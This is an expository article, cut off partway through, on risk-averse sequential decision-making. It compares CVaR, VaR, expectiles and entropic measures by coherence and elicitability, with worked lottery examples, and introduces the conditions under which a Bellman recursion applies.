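# Risk-averse sequential decisions with CVaR and expectile objectives: when dynamic programming applies

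## The decision problem and the risk measures

In risk-averse sequential decision-making, an agent takes a series of actions under uncertainty and gives bad outcomes more weight than an average would. The subject draws on operations research, mathematical finance and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act from rewards. Its standard model is the Markov decision process, which goes back to Richard Bellman's work in the 1950s. In the classical version, the agent maximises its expected total reward. It can do this by dynamic programming, which computes the value of each state from the values of the states that can come next.

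Expected reward is a poor objective when a rare outcome is catastrophic. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions in Markov Decision Processes* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) gives the example of planning a path to an organ for surgery, where the shortest route may run too close to an artery or a nerve. An agent can guard against such outcomes by replacing the mean with a risk measure, a function that turns a random outcome into a single number. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a standard measure in banking regulation, averages the worst outcomes. The expectile is a mean that weights shortfalls more heavily than excesses. Both are easy to compute for a single gamble but harder to optimise over a series of decisions, because Bellman's equation holds for the mean of the total reward but generally fails for its CVaR or expectile.

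### Markov decision processes and the Bellman equation

A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function and a table of transition probabilities. At step $t$ the agent observes the state $S_t$ and takes an action $A_t$. The process then moves to a new state $S_{t+1}$ with probability $P(S_{t+1} \mid S_t, A_t)$, and the agent collects the reward $r_t = r(S_t, A_t, S_{t+1})$. The word "Markov" refers to the transition probabilities, which depend on the current state and action and on nothing earlier. The return is the sum of the rewards over one run,

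$$Z = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t ,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The horizon $T$ may be infinite, in which case $\gamma$ must be below 1 to keep the sum finite. In short problems $\gamma$ is often 1 and the return is a plain total.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The agent can use only what it has observed, so the most general policy is a function of the whole history of states and actions (*Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures*, 2020). A Markov policy depends only on the current state, and a stationary policy is a Markov policy that applies the same rule at every step. With ten states and four actions, a deterministic stationary policy is a list of ten entries. A history-dependent policy needs an entry for every possible history, and there are about a billion of these after five steps.

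For the expected return the agent can ignore almost all of this. Write $V(s)$ for the largest expected return available from state $s$ in the infinite-horizon discounted problem. It satisfies the Bellman equation

$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,\bigl[\, r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s') \,\bigr],$$

and an agent that takes a maximising action in every state follows an optimal policy, which is therefore stationary. With a finite horizon the same equation links the value at one step to the value at the next, and the agent solves it backwards from the end.

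The equation can also be used to compute $V$. Substituting any guess for $V$ into the right-hand side gives a better guess on the left. Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026) recall in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* that this operation is a contraction, so each pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, forty-four passes cut the error at least a hundredfold. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023) state the corresponding theorem for infinite state spaces, under continuity and compactness conditions, in the survey *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*.

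All of this rests on a property of the mean called the tower property. For any random quantity $Z$ and any information $Y$,

$$\mathbb{E}[Z] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,\mathbb{E}[Z \mid Y]\,\bigr].$$

Suppose the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$. Once it knows the next state $s'$, its expected return is $r(s,a,s')$ plus $\gamma$ times the expected return from $s'$ onwards. Averaging these values over $s'$, weighted by probability, gives the expected return from $s$. This is the tower property, and it means that the calculation needs no other information about the future. Because the weights are fixed and non-negative, the agent can maximise the sum by maximising the expected return separately at every next state. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that most risk measures lack the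 tower property when applied to the whole return.

### Value-at-risk and CVaR

Consider a lottery $X$ that pays 10 with probability 0.9 and −90 with probability 0.1. Its mean is 9 − 9 = 0, so an agent that maximises the mean is indifferent between playing and declining, but most people would decline.

The simplest way to express that preference is through a quantile. Value-at-risk (VaR) at level $\alpha$ is the $\alpha$-quantile of the outcome, and the upper one where the quantile is not unique:

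$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha[X] = \sup\{\, z : \mathbb{P}(X < z) \le \alpha \,\}.$$

For the lottery, VaR at 0.2 is 10, since the chance of getting less than 10 is only 0.1. It would still be 10 if the bad outcome were −90,000. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) lists this insensitivity to the size of a loss among the main defects of VaR.

CVaR at level $\alpha$ looks into the tail and averages the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes:

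$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[X] = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \mathrm{VaR}_\beta[X]\, d\beta .$$

The worst fifth of the lottery consists of the 0.1 of probability at −90 and another 0.1 taken from the probability at 10, so its average is (−90 + 10)/2 = −40. The definition that Acerbi and Tasche recommend gives this value because it corrects for the surplus probability at the quantile. Many texts instead describe CVaR as the mean outcome given that the outcome is no better than VaR. That description is correct for continuous distributions but wrong for this lottery at level 0.2. VaR is 10 and every outcome is at most 10, so the conditional mean is the ordinary mean, 0.

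They also show that CVaR is the steadier quantity to estimate. If we sort $n$ independent outcomes and average the lowest $\alpha n$ (rounded down), the average converges to CVaR for any distribution. The largest outcome included in that average need not converge. For the lottery at level 0.1, it keeps jumping between −90 and 10 as $n$ grows, while the average converges to −90.

A second formula for CVaR turns the average into an optimisation problem:

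$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[X] = \max_{y}\; \Bigl\{\, y - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(y - X)_+\bigr] \Bigr\},$$

where $(x)_+$ is $x$ if positive and 0 otherwise. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999) built their method for reducing the risk of large portfolio losses on the equivalent formula for losses. One way to read it, close to the interpretation that Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz give for a wider family of measures, is that the agent commits itself in advance to spending an amount $y$ and pays a penalty of $1/\alpha$ for every unit by which the outcome falls short. Raising $y$ by one unit gains 1 and costs $\mathbb{P}(X<y)/\alpha$ in expected penalties. It pays to go on raising $y$ until the probability of a shortfall reaches $\alpha$, so VaR is always a maximiser. For the lottery at level 0.2 the expression equals $0.5y - 45$ between −90 and 10 and $-4y$ above 10. It peaks at $y = 10$, where its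 value is −40.

The formula is useful for sequential problems because, for any fixed $y$, it reduces to the expectation of a function of the outcome, and expectations have the tower property.

CVaR is also called average value-at-risk, tail value-at-risk, expected shortfall or superquantile, which are all the same quantity up to sign. Benyamine and colleagues warn that the "conditional risk mappings" of some multi-stage models are not CVaR.

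### The expectile

The mean of $X$ is the number $y$ that minimises the expected squared error $\mathbb{E}[(X-y)^2]$. The expectile at level $\alpha$ comes from the same problem with unequal weights on the two sides:

$$e_\alpha[X] = \arg\min_y \; (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(y - X)_+^2\bigr] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(X - y)_+^2\bigr].$$

At $\alpha = 1/2$ the weights are equal and the expectile is the mean. When $\alpha < 1/2$, outcomes below $y$ get more weight than outcomes above it, which lowers the expectile. *Asymmetric Least Squares Estimation and Testing* (Newey and Powell, 1987) introduced the criterion for linear regression, as an alternative to quantile regression that is much easier to compute.

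Setting the derivative with respect to $y$ to zero gives a balance equation, which the expectile $e$ alone satisfies:

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(X - e)_+\bigr] = (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(e - X)_+\bigr].$$

The expectile at level 0.1 is the value at which the expected excess is nine times the expected shortfall. For the lottery, the equation is 0.1 × 0.9 × (10 − $e$) = 0.9 × 0.1 × ($e$ + 90), which gives $e$ = −40. At −40, the expected excess is 0.9 × 50 = 45, which is nine times the expected shortfall of 0.1 × 50 = 5.

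The balance equation contains no squares, so it makes sense for any outcome with a finite mean, even one with infinite variance. *Integrated expectile-based measures of inequality* (2026) therefore uses it to define the expectile. *Circular Expectiles* (2026) also requires only a finite mean, because it subtracts a term that does not involve $y$ from the squared loss, and it notes that the minimiser is always unique.

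The lottery's CVaR at 0.2 and its expectile at 0.1 agree because both calculations end up giving its two outcomes equal weight. In general the levels of the two measures do not correspond:

| Level α | VaR of the lottery | CVaR of the lottery | Expectile of the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −90 | −90 | −57.9 |
| 0.1 | 10 | −90 | −40 |
| 0.2 | 10 | −40 | −20.8 |
| 0.5 | 10 | −10 | 0 |

As $\alpha$ falls to 0, both CVaR and the expectile approach the worst possible outcome. CVaR rises with $\alpha$ and reaches the mean only at $\alpha = 1$. The expectile equals the mean at $\alpha = 1/2$ and approaches the best possible outcome as $\alpha$ rises to 1, so a risk-averse agent uses $\alpha < 1/2$.

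The measures also differ in whether they respond to gains outside the tail. If the lottery's prize rises from 10 to 110, CVaR at 0.1 stays at −90 because the prize lies outside the worst tenth of outcomes, but the expectile at 0.1 rises from −40 to 10. An agent with an expectile objective will therefore accept a bad tail if the possible gains are large enough. Whether this is desirable depends on the application. Both measures are coherent at cautious levels (roughly, they never penalise diversification), and the expectile is also elicitable, so an agent can learn it by regression on samples.

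### Static and nested objectives

With a series of rewards there are two natural places to apply a risk measure $\rho$. A static objective applies it once, to the whole return:

$$\max_\pi \; \rho\bigl( r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \bigr),$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all policies, including the history-dependent ones. A nested objective applies it afresh at every step:

$$\max_\pi \; \rho\Bigl( r_0 + \gamma\,\rho\bigl( r_1 + \gamma\,\rho( r_2 + \dots ) \bigr) \Bigr),$$

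where each inner $\rho$ takes into account the state that the process has reached by then. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR*, use the common alternative name for the nested kind, dynamic risk. If $\rho$ is the mean, the tower property makes the two formulas equal. For other measures they usually differ, sometimes by a lot.

Two independent, undiscounted plays of the lottery show that static and nested values can differ. The total is 20 with probability 0.81, −80 with probability 0.18 and −180 with probability 0.01. The static expectile of this total at 0.1 is about −51.4. The nested expectile is −80, the sum of −40 for each play. CVaR at 0.1 is −90 when static and −180 when nested. CVaR at 0.2 is −80 both ways, but this is a coincidence of the numbers in this example.

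The static objective is easier to explain to the people affected by the result. A static CVaR of −80 at level 0.2 means that the worst fifth of runs average −80. A nested value generally has no such interpretation, because it is a risk measure of risk measures, but it is easier to compute because its formula is already recursive.

In both formulas the agent knows the transition probabilities, and the risk comes from how a particular run turns out. Benyamine and colleagues contrast this with a setting where the probabilities themselves are uncertain, and the agent averages over runs and applies the risk measure to its uncertainty about the model. The two settings share much of their mathematics, but a theorem about one does not necessarily hold for the other.

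### Converting between rewards and costs

Much of the literature works with costs or losses, where lower is better, and the same level can then mean the opposite attitude. In the cost convention of Patel, Gupte and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning with an expectile-based objective*, expectile levels above 1/2 are the risk-averse ones. The conversion flips both the sign and the level:

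$$e_\alpha[X] = -\,e_{1-\alpha}[-X].$$

The lottery, written as a cost of −10 with probability 0.9 and 90 with probability 0.1, has a 0.9-expectile of 40. *Expectile Risk Quadrangle and Applications* (Kuzmenko, Malandii and Uryasev, 2023) gives an equivalent rule in a different parametrisation.

CVaR follows the same pattern when authors define it for losses with a confidence level. For a loss $L$ and confidence level $\beta$, Kuzmenko and colleagues use

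$$\mathrm{CVaR}^{\text{loss}}_\beta[L] = \min_{c}\; \Bigl\{\, c + \frac{1}{1-\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(L - c)_+\bigr] \Bigr\}, \qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[X] = -\,\mathrm{CVaR}^{\text{loss}}_{1-\alpha}[-X].$$

The lottery's loss has a CVaR of 40 at confidence level 0.8. Acerbi and Tasche, like Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, apply CVaR to rewards and keep the small level but reverse the sign of the result, so they would also report 40, at level 0.2.

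These differences cause no errors if a reader converts all the conventions together. Hau and colleagues found that an earlier paper on decision processes applies the loss formula to rewards without negating them. This gives the average of the best outcomes, which is not a coherent measure of reward. For the lottery at confidence level 0.8, that average is 10, while the average of the worst outcomes is −40.

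The definition of VaR also varies. Godbout and Durand use the lower quantile, which is −90 for the lottery at level 0.1, while Hau and colleagues use the upper quantile, which is 10. CVaR is the same under either choice.

### A two-state example

A small decision problem can distinguish the objectives and algorithms in this field. Hau and colleagues devised it as a counterexample, in which the agent makes one decision after one random event and before another. The process starts in state $s_1$ or $s_2$ with probability 1/2 each, and the agent observes the state. In $s_1$ it chooses between a risky action and a safe one. In $s_2$ it has no choice and receives a fixed payment. The run then ends, so the return is that single reward.

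Version A has the original payoffs. Version B is an adaptation that changes only the payment in $s_2$.

| Starting state | Action | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ (probability 0.5) | Risky | −50 with probability 0.4, 100 with probability 0.6 | −50 with probability 0.4, 100 with probability 0.6 |
| $s_1$ (probability 0.5) | Safe | 0 | 0 |
| $s_2$ (probability 0.5) | None available | 10 | −100 |

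## Choosing a risk measure: coherence and elicitability

The agent needs a risk measure to solve the two-state problem. Most of the debate about which one to use comes from mathematical finance and concerns two properties, coherence and elicitability. A measure is coherent if it follows a set of rules for ranking and combining gambles, and elicitable if its value minimises an expected loss. Of these properties, VaR has only elicitability, CVaR has only coherence, and the expectile has both at cautious levels.

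### The coherence axioms

Artzner and colleagues introduced coherence in 1999. For rewards, a measure $\rho$ is coherent if it obeys four rules for all outcomes $X$ and $Y$:

- If $X \ge Y$ in every case, then $\rho[X] \ge \rho[Y]$.
- Adding a sure amount $c$ adds $c$ to the value: $\rho[X + c] = \rho[X] + c$.
- Scaling the stakes scales the value: $\rho[\lambda X] = \lambda \rho[X]$ for $\lambda \ge 0$.
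- Combining gambles never hurts: $\rho[X + Y] \ge \rho[X] + \rho[Y]$.

In the finance literature, which usually reverses the sign, the last inequality points the other way and its name is subadditivity.

VaR violates the last rule. In the earlier lottery, which pays 10 with probability 0.9 and −90 with probability 0.1, one play has a VaR of 10 at level 0.1. Two independent plays together lose money with probability 0.19, and the VaR of their total is −80, far below the required minimum of 20. At the same level, the CVaR and the expectile of the total are both higher than the sums for the separate plays, so both measures satisfy the rule in this example.

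VaR does reflect the benefit of diversification for some families of distributions, including the normal distribution at levels below one half. Emmer, Kratz and Tasche (2015), in *What is the best risk measure in practice?*, therefore consider it a more serious defect that VaR does not depend on the size of losses beyond the quantile.

### Risk envelopes

A coherent measure can also be written as a worst-case mean:

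$$\rho[X] = \min_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \mathbb{E}[QX].$$

Here $Q$ is a density, a non-negative random variable with mean 1 that multiplies the probability of each outcome. The set $\mathcal{Q}$ of permitted densities is called the risk envelope. With finitely many outcomes, every coherent measure has this form. In general, a coherent measure has this form if it satisfies a mild continuity condition.

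A worst-case mean is coherent. Every reweighted mean satisfies the first three rules, so their minimum does too. The fourth rule holds because the agent must apply the same density to $X$ and $Y$ when it evaluates $X+Y$, but can use the worst density for each when it evaluates them separately. The separate values therefore add up to at most the value of the sum.

The envelope of CVaR at level $\alpha$ contains every density that never exceeds $1/\alpha$. At level 0.2 the limit is 5, so the worst case for the lottery raises the probability of −90 from 0.1 to 0.5 and leaves 0.5 for the outcome 10, which gives a mean of −40.

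The expectile limits the ratio between densities instead. Kuzmenko and colleagues give its envelope for losses. In terms of rewards, for $\alpha \le 1/2$, it contains every density with

$$\frac{\max Q}{\min Q} \le \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}.$$

At level 0.1 the largest ratio is 9. The worst case for the lottery puts a density of 5 on −90 and 5/9 on 10, so the new probabilities are again 0.5 each and the mean is again −40.

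The balance equation yields the worst density for any distribution. Solving it for $e$ where possible gives

$$e = \frac{(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}[X \mathbf{1}_{X<e}] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}[X \mathbf{1}_{X \ge e}]}{(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{P}(X<e) + \alpha\,\mathbb{P}(X \ge e)} ,$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The expectile is therefore a weighted mean in which outcomes below it count $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ times as heavily as outcomes above it.

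The two envelopes weight good outcomes differently. A CVaR density may be zero, and at level 0.1 the worst density for the lottery gives the prize no weight. Drapeau and Tadese (2019), in *Dual Representation of Expectile Based Expected Shortfall and Its Properties*, write the expectile condition as explicit bounds, which imply that an expectile density always lies between $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ and $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$. At level 0.1, every outcome therefore keeps at least one-ninth of its probability. This is why a larger prize raised the lottery's expectile but left its CVaR unchanged.

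The upper bound also places the expectile's envelope inside that of a CVaR, so

$$e_\alpha[X] \ge \mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha/(1-\alpha)}[X].$$

For the lottery at $\alpha = 0.1$, the expectile is −40 and the CVaR at level 1/9 is −80, so the bound can be loose. *Relative Bound and Asymptotic Comparison of Expectile with Respect to Expected Shortfall* (2019) studies bounds in both directions.

The largest density also limits how much an error in the data can change the result. If the average absolute change in outcomes is $d$, CVaR at 0.1 changes by at most $10d$ and the expectile at 0.1 by at most $9d$, so their worst-case sensitivity is similar at this level.

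### Elicitability and the mixture test

A measure $\rho$ is elicitable for a class of distributions if some loss $S(y, x)$ makes $\rho[X]$ the only minimiser of $\mathbb{E}[S(y,X)]$ over $y$, for every $X$ in the class. Squared error does this for the mean, and the asymmetric squared error does it for the expectile. The loss for the $\alpha$-quantile is

$$S(y,x) = (\mathbf{1}_{x<y} - \alpha)(y - x),$$

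which charges $1-\alpha$ per unit when the outcome falls below the estimate and $\alpha$ per unit when it lies above.

Such a loss lets us rank competing estimates by their average loss on observed outcomes, without knowing the true distribution. The loss must match the quantity being estimated. Ziegel (2013), in *Coherence and elicitability*, recalls a simulation by Tilmann Gneiting in which a badly chosen loss ranked skilful forecasts below a forecast of no change. Learning algorithms also need a matching loss, because they adjust an estimate by reducing its loss on samples.

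Kent Osband's 1985 doctoral thesis gives a condition that every elicitable measure must satisfy. If the measure assigns the same value $t$ to two distributions, it must also assign $t$ to any mixture of them. This is because $t$ minimises the expected loss under each distribution, so it also minimises the weighted average of the two expected losses, which is the expected loss under the mixture. A measure that satisfies this condition has convex level sets.

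CVaR fails the test. At level 0.5, compare a sure payment of 0 with a gamble that pays −10 with probability 0.25 and 10 otherwise. The worst half of the gamble consists of equal parts of −10 and 10, so its CVaR is 0, the same as for the sure payment. An even mixture of the two pays −10 with probability 0.125, 0 with probability 0.5 and 10 with probability 0.375. Its worst half contains all of the −10 and is otherwise filled with zeros:

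$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.5} = \frac{0.125 \times (-10) + 0.375 \times 0}{0.5} = -2.5 .$$

The tens that offset the loss in the original gamble are no longer in the tail. No loss function can have its only minimum at CVaR for all three distributions. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, was the first to conclude that CVaR is not elicitable, although Stefan Weber had published an example of the mixture failure in 2006.

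The expectile passes because its balance equation is linear in the distribution. With all terms on one side, the equation is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\alpha (X - e)_+ - (1-\alpha)(e - X)_+\bigr] = 0 .$$

If this expectation is zero under two distributions, it is zero under any mixture of them. For example, the same two gambles both have expectile 0 at level 0.25. In their mixture, the weighted excess is 0.25 × 0.375 × 10 and the weighted shortfall is 0.75 × 0.125 × 10. Both equal 0.9375, so the mixture's expectile is also 0.

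Quantiles also pass, since the probability of falling below a given number is also linear in the distribution. A small change in the definition can change this result. *Lambda-quantiles under the microscope* (2026) examines quantiles whose level varies with the outcome, and some of these fail.

A measure can pass the test and still not be elicitable. The worst possible outcome passes, because any mixture of two gambles with the same worst outcome also has that worst outcome. But Ziegel shows that no loss function elicits it. Suppose a gamble pays −90 with some tiny probability and 10 otherwise. The expected loss would have to be lower at the estimate −90 than at 10, however small that probability became. In the limit, the gamble becomes a sure payment of 10, and the loss at −90 would be no higher than at 10, but 10 should be the only minimiser. The expectile tends to the worst outcome as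 $\alpha$ falls to 0, so it loses its elicitability in that limit.

### Why only expectiles have both properties

Ziegel proved that a coherent and elicitable risk measure that is law-invariant, meaning it depends only on the distribution of the outcome, must be an expectile with $\alpha \le 1/2$. The theorem assumes bounded outcomes, a probability space that can carry continuous distributions, and elicitability for a class that includes all gambles with two outcomes.

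Whether CVaR is elicitable depends on the class of distributions. Among normal distributions that share a known standard deviation, CVaR is the mean minus a constant, so a shifted squared error elicits it. An agent that does not know the shape of its return distribution in advance cannot rely on this method.

The proof begins with a gamble that pays $a$ with probability $p$ and a larger amount $b$ otherwise. By the shifting and scaling rules, its value must be a weighted average

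$$\rho = w_p\, a + (1 - w_p)\, b ,$$

where the weight $w_p$ depends only on $p$. Ziegel then mixes a sure payment of 1 with a two-outcome gamble that also has the value 1. The mixture must keep this value, and that ties together the weights for different probabilities. Apart from the worst-case measure, which the earlier argument excludes, the only weights that remain are those with

$$\frac{w_p}{1 - w_p} = k\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

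for some constant $k \ge 1$. The measure has to multiply the odds of the bad outcome by the same factor, whatever those odds are.

The expectile at level $\alpha$ multiplies the odds of the lottery's bad outcome by $k = (1-\alpha)/\alpha$. At level 0.1, $k = 9$, so odds of 1 to 9 become even. CVaR at level 0.2 also multiplies those odds by 9. But if the bad outcome has probability 0.05, CVaR at the same level gives it a weight of 0.25, which multiplies its odds by only 6.3.

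The last step extends the result from two outcomes to all bounded distributions. It uses a theorem of Shigeo Kusuoka, by which every law-invariant coherent measure is the smallest of a family of weighted averages of CVaRs at different levels. The mixture condition determines which averages matter, and the smallest of these is

$$e_\alpha[X] = \min_{0<p<1} \frac{p(1-C)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_p[X] + C\,\mathbb{E}[X]}{p(1-C) + C}, \qquad C = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

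It also follows that a single fixed average of CVaRs, known as a spectral risk measure, is elicitable only if it is the mean, so averaging CVaR over several levels does not make it elicitable.

Bellini and Bignozzi (2015), in *On elicitable risk measures*, reached the same conclusion independently, with conditions on the loss instead. They require it to reward accuracy, which means that moving an estimate further from the true value never improves its expected score. As Wang and Ziegel (2015) explain, these conditions are stricter than the usual definition of elicitability, but they lead to results beyond the coherent case. Any elicitable measure that is monotone and shifts with sure amounts must then be a shortfall risk measure. Its value is the number $y$ that solves

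$$\mathbb{E}[u(X - y)] = 0$$

for some increasing function $u$. The expectile uses a function made of two straight lines, with slope $1-\alpha$ below zero and $\alpha$ above. Other choices of $u$ give measures that are elicitable but do not scale with the stakes.

Delbaen, Bellini and colleagues (2014), in *Risk Measures with the CxLS property*, confirmed the theorem under weaker conditions than Weber's earlier classification needed. The theorem has three proofs from different assumptions, so it does not seem to depend on a technicality. However, it concerns estimation for a single gamble and does not settle whether the result helps with a Bellman recursion.

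### Eliciting VaR and CVaR together

Ziegel left open whether a loss could elicit VaR and CVaR as a pair. Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, showed that it can, under mild conditions. One loss that works, for an estimate $v$ of VaR and an estimate $c$ of CVaR, is

$$S(v, c, x) = e^{c}\Bigl( c - 1 - v + \frac{1}{\alpha}(v - x)_+ \Bigr).$$

For any fixed $c$, the best $v$ maximises $v - \mathbb{E}[(v-X)_+]/\alpha$. By the optimisation formula for CVaR, the maximiser is VaR and the maximum is CVaR. Embrechts, Mao and colleagues (2021) describe this relationship in general terms. Substituting the maximum leaves $e^c(c - 1 - \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[X])$, which is smallest at $c = \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[X]$.

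The mixture counterexample does not apply to the pair (VaR, CVaR). The sure payment and the gamble have the same CVaR at level 0.5, but their VaRs are 0 and 10. Because their pairs differ, Osband's condition places no constraint on the mixture.

Fissler and Ziegel extend the result to finite averages of CVaRs, provided that the matching quantiles are also estimated. Wang and Wei (2018), in *Risk Functionals With Convex Level Sets*, show that, under a continuity assumption, CVaR is the only coherent measure that is additive for risks that move together and can be elicited together with VaR at a single level.

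Joint elicitability is weaker than elicitability of CVaR alone. Brehmer (2017) notes in *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* that the loss can only compare joint estimates of VaR and CVaR. A forecaster with a good CVaR estimate and a poor VaR estimate may score worse than one with a good VaR estimate and a poor CVaR estimate, and we can't tell from the score which estimate was wrong. For continuous distributions, Emmer and colleagues suggest a two-step alternative that estimates the quantile, then averages the outcomes beyond it. Each step has its own valid loss, but they caution that the combination is not guaranteed to identify the best forecasting model.

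### The case against expectiles

The expectile would be the obvious choice if only elicitability and coherence mattered, but Emmer and colleagues prefer CVaR for two main reasons.

One drawback of the expectile is that it is harder to interpret than CVaR, which refers to a fixed share of outcomes. A lottery can fall below its 0.1-expectile with probability 0.1, but a fair coin toss for 0 or 1 has a 0.1-expectile of 0.1 and falls below it half the time.

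The expectile can be interpreted in two ways. First, the balance equation implies that a gamble has a non-negative expectile at level 0.1 exactly when its expected gains are at least nine times its expected losses. The lottery's expected gains and losses are both 9, so the ratio is only one and the expectile is negative. Second, the formula with the minimum over $p$ expresses the expectile as a weighted average of the mean and a CVaR. Ziegel's proof shows that the minimizing $p$ is the probability of an outcome no higher than the expectile. For the lottery at 0.1, the expectile is 4/9 of the CVaR at 0.1 plus 5/9 of the mean. This describes the tail, but the CVaR level and the weights depend on the distribution. CVaR remains the better choice if a safety requirement concerns a stated fraction of runs.

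The other objection concerns risks that move together. Two outcomes are comonotonic if both are non-decreasing functions of the same underlying factor, so that neither can hedge the other. CVaR is additive for such outcomes and gives no credit for combining them, but the expectile may give some. Suppose the economy is bad, fair or good with equal probability. One asset pays 70 unless the economy is bad, and another pays 70 only if it is good. At level 0.25 the expectiles are:

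| Payment | Bad | Fair | Good | Expectile at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First asset | 0 | 70 | 70 | 28 |
| Second asset | 0 | 0 | 70 | 10 |
| Both | 0 | 70 | 140 | 42 |

The separate values add up to 38, so the expectile shows a diversification benefit of 4 even though there is no diversification. This gap arises because, within the envelope, the worst density for the second asset gives extra weight to the fair state, while the worst density for the total does not. If the two payments were exact multiples of each other, the benefit would disappear. Emmer and colleagues warn that users of expectiles may therefore overlook risk concentrations caused by non-linear dependence.

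Ziegel's theorem shows that the mean is the only law-invariant risk measure that is coherent, elicitable and additive for comonotonic risks. If coherence is dropped, the only elicitable measures with this additivity are the mean and VaR, a result of Kou and Peng that Santos, Righi and Horta (2024) report in *The limitations of comonotonic additive risk measures*. Any other elicitable measure that responds to the whole tail therefore gives some false credit for diversification when comonotonic risks are combined.

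Santos and colleagues collect other drawbacks of additivity. For example, an investor who trades off the mean against a spectral measure such as CVaR puts either everything or nothing into the risky portfolio. This doesn't favor the expectile, which produces the same all-or-nothing choice because any coherent measure is linear in the share invested in a single risky portfolio.

Martin gives a more practical reply in *Expectiles behave as expected*. A bank often needs to know how much each position contributes to its total risk, and these contributions are essentially the same under the expectile as under CVaR. Martin also doubts that CVaR's lack of elicitability is an insurmountable problem. Emmer and colleagues also cite the view that elicitability matters for comparing estimation methods but not for checking a single method against data.

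These arguments mostly concern banks, which estimate the risk of a given portfolio and report it to a regulator. An agent that learns from samples has to estimate risk for many states and keep updating the estimates, so it benefits more from a risk measure that is the unique minimiser of a single expected loss. It can still use CVaR, but it has to learn a quantile as well.

### Six measures compared

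Two further measures appear often in work on sequential decisions. The entropic risk measure with risk aversion $\beta > 0$ is

$$\mathrm{ERM}_\beta[X] = -\frac{1}{\beta} \ln \mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{-\beta X}\bigr].$$

The entropic risk measure is not coherent, because doubling the payments does not double its value. At $\beta = 0.01$ the lottery has an entropic value of −5.9, but doubling all its payments gives −29.4 instead of −11.7. The measure is elicitable because it is a one-to-one function of the mean of $e^{-\beta X}$, and squared error elicits means. The expected loss $\mathbb{E}[(e^{-\beta y} - e^{-\beta X})^2]$ is smallest at $y = \mathrm{ERM}_\beta[X]$.

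Entropic value-at-risk (EVaR) at level $\alpha$ restores the scaling by optimising over $\beta$:

$$\mathrm{EVaR}_\alpha[X] = \sup_{\beta > 0} \Bigl\{ \mathrm{ERM}_\beta[X] + \frac{\ln \alpha}{\beta} \Bigr\}.$$

EVaR is coherent, and its envelope contains the densities with $\mathbb{E}[Q \ln Q] \le \ln(1/\alpha)$. If the worst outcome has probability $\alpha$ or more, the envelope includes a density that puts all the weight on that outcome, so EVaR equals the worst outcome. For the lottery, EVaR at level 0.1 is −90. An expectile at a positive level lies above the worst outcome unless the payment is certain. EVaR with $\alpha < 1$ is therefore not an expectile, and by Ziegel's theorem it is not elicitable.

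| Risk measure | Coherent | Elicitable | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Yes | Yes | Squared error elicits it |
| VaR | No | Yes, where the quantile is unique | Two plays of the lottery have a VaR of −80 at level 0.1, against a sum of 20 |
| CVaR, α < 1 | Yes | No, but the pair with VaR is | Mixing two gambles with CVaR 0 gives −2.5 |
| Expectile, α ≤ 1/2 | Yes | Yes | Asymmetric squared error elicits it |
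| Entropic risk, β > 0 | No | Yes | Doubling the lottery's stakes multiplies its value by about five |
| EVaR, α < 1 | Yes | No | It can equal the worst outcome, so it is not an expectile |

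## Testing whether an objective has a Bellman recursion

An agent can optimise a risk measure of its whole return by working backwards from the last step only if the choice that looks best in a later state is also best for the whole plan. Neither coherence nor elicitability determines whether this condition holds, and it often fails for both the expectile and CVaR.

### Two conditions for optimising backwards

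Dynamic programming works backward from the last decisions. In each late state, the agent compares the available continuations, meaning the distributions of the rewards still to come, and keeps the one with the highest value. It then moves back a step and does not revisit that choice. Each step back can add earlier rewards to the continuation and mix it with the continuations of other states that might have occurred instead. The method therefore requires that neither operation change how the continuations rank.

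Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, turned this idea into a test for undiscounted problems with a finite horizon. Suppose that a measure $\rho$ ranks the distribution $\mu$ at least as high as $\nu$. Two conditions must then hold for every third distribution $\eta$, every probability $\lambda$ and every sure amount $c$:

$$\text{Independence:}\quad \rho[\lambda\mu + (1-\lambda)\eta] \;\ge\; \rho[\lambda\nu + (1-\lambda)\eta],$$

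$$\text{Translation:}\quad \rho[\mu + c] \;\ge\; \rho[\nu + c].$$

Here $\lambda\mu + (1-\lambda)\eta$ is a gamble in which the agent faces $\mu$ with probability $\lambda$ and $\eta$ with probability $1-\lambda$, and $\mu + c$ is $\mu$ with $c$ added to every outcome.

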